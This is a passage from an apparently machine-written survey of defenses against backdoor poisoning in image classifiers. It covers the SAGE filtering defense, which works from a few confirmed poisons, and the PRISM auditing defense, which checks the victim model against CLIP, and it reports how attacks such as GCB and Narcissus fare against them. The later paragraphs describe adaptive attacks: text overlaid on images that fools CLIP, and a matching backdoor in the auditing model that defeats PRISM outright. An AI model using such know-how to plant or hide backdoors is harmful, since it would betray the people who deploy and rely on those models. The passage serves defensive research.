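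GCB is harder to remove than FLIP with three of the four methods. This may be because training on ordinary photographs, which have at most a slight colour cast, does not correct the model's response to the heavy cast in GCB's test images.

The MCR column also disagrees with the averages that the same paper reports. Its three clean-label results average 97.7%, not 82.5%.

A defender with no trusted set can try to make one. Xu and colleagues gave the same four methods the trusted group from the CLIP-guided split. This raised the number of method-attack pairs with an ASR of 20% or less from 23 to 35, out of 44. MCR improved most, with its ASR falling from 99.3% to 2.5% on CTRL and from 100% to 1.4% on LC. But GCB still had an ASR of 92.4% under MCR, and its ASR under I-BAU rose from 12.8% to 86.4%. GCB can work with 45 false labels, so these methods may fail if the split misses a few dozen.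 Filtered data can be much larger than a verified set, but it isn't a safe substitute against this attack.

Trusted examples can also help set a threshold. With 1,000 of them, Dey and Islam set one that flags 5% of clean images, and it caught 81.9% of the flips in the dog attack. A threshold that flags only 2% of clean images caught 38.8%. Their fixed threshold, which needs no trusted data, caught 67.7%.

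### SAGE: learning from a few confirmed poisons

Defenders who inspect data carefully enough to verify clean examples may also find some poisoned ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds. Its default verified set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, with two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons.

That is too few to train a classifier on, so SAGE compares images instead. Han and colleagues train an encoder on CIFAR-100, freeze it, and give each remaining training image *i* the score

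*g*(*i*) = Σ over verified poisons of exp(τ sim(*i*, *j*)) / Σ over all verified images of exp(τ sim(*i*, *j*)),

where sim is the cosine similarity of two images' features and τ sets how strongly the closest images dominate. The defender deletes every image with a score of at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13, close to one of the values the encoder learned, and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean examples. Its score is 0.83, even though the clean examples outnumber the poisons by ten to one.

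Han and colleagues tested SAGE against four clean-label backdoors, each poisoning 10% of the target class. Three of them use a known trigger on images selected to strengthen the attack. SAGE reduced the attack success rate from 93.7% to 34.0% with SIG's stripes, from 93.8% to 46.2% with Blend's trigger, and from 89.7% to 27.2% with a BadNets patch. It reduced the success rate of the fourth attack, Narcissus, from 91.2% to 13.1%. Clean accuracy dropped by 2.4 points for Narcissus and by half a point or less for the others.

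Each of these reductions still leaves a usable backdoor. FLARE brought all four below 11%, but it reduced clean accuracy to between 46% and 55%. Han and colleagues did not include ABL, which removed SIG completely in Wu and colleagues' tests with selected images.

Finding the two confirmed poisons may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. A defender would need forensic evidence or a victim's report of an attack rather than a quick look through the data.

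Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against CTRL, FLIP or GCB. SAGE seems poorly suited to the last two because its score doesn't use an image's class label. If a confirmed poison is an untouched truck labeled "deer", SAGE will tend to delete other trucks that resemble it, including correctly labeled ones. They also describe, but did not run, an attack on SAGE's main assumption, in which the attacker makes the poisoned images less similar to one another.

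### PRISM: checking pictures as they arrive

All these defenses try to produce a clean model. A defender who has only the finished model can instead check its answers. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, call their version PRISM. It runs each incoming picture through both the victim model and a vision-language model such as CLIP. If the victim model predicts class *ŷ*, PRISM computes

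Δ = exp(*S*(*ŷ*) − max over *c* ≠ *ŷ* of *S*(*c*)),

where *S*(*c*) is the vision-language model's score for class *c*. For a truck that the victim model calls an airplane, *S* might be 2 for "airplane" and 5 for "truck", which gives a Δ of 0.05. PRISM accepts the victim's answer if Δ is above a threshold for the predicted class, and otherwise returns the vision-language model's answer. The threshold is about two standard deviations below that class's average Δ, with a correction for skewed distributions.

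PRISM updates these statistics as pictures arrive. It also averages the features of accepted pictures in each class and includes similarity to those averages in *S*, so it depends less on class names over time.

On CIFAR-10, PRISM left ASRs of 2.2% for SIG, 1.1% for FLIP, 4.4% for GCB, and zero for CTRL and LC. The paper's claim of less than 1% refers to the average over eleven attacks, which is 0.8%. The crossed pattern largely disappears here because PRISM examines the triggered test image rather than the training data, where clean-label and clean-image attacks differ. The test image still shows a truck whether the attacker changed the training images or their labels.

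CLIP alone, without the victim model, gave an even lower average ASR of 0.4%, but its clean accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 93.2% for PRISM. PRISM's main benefit is therefore that it keeps most of the victim model's accuracy. This matters more on traffic signs, where CLIP alone classifies 25.1% correctly and PRISM 93.4%, though the undefended model reaches 98.0%. PRISM also cut BPP's ASR on SVHN to 1.6%, where the CLIP-guided defense had failed. The running averages may explain this, since CLIP's features can separate digits that it cannot match to their names.

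An attacker who knows about PRISM can add text to an image. When Xu and colleagues put the word "Plane" in red in the corner of test images, CLIP alone classified 60.1% of them as airplanes, and the attack success rate (ASR) against PRISM rose from 1.3% to 15.6%. The ASR stayed below 20% when they flooded the system with triggered images, which made up more than 90% of the stream.

PRISM fails completely, with an ASR of 100%, if the vision-language model has a backdoor with the same trigger and target class as the victim model's. The CLIP-guided defense kept the ASR to 0.1% against the same kind of double backdoor. It could still use the victim model's training losses, whereas PRISM has no other evidence to use when both models give the same wrong answer.
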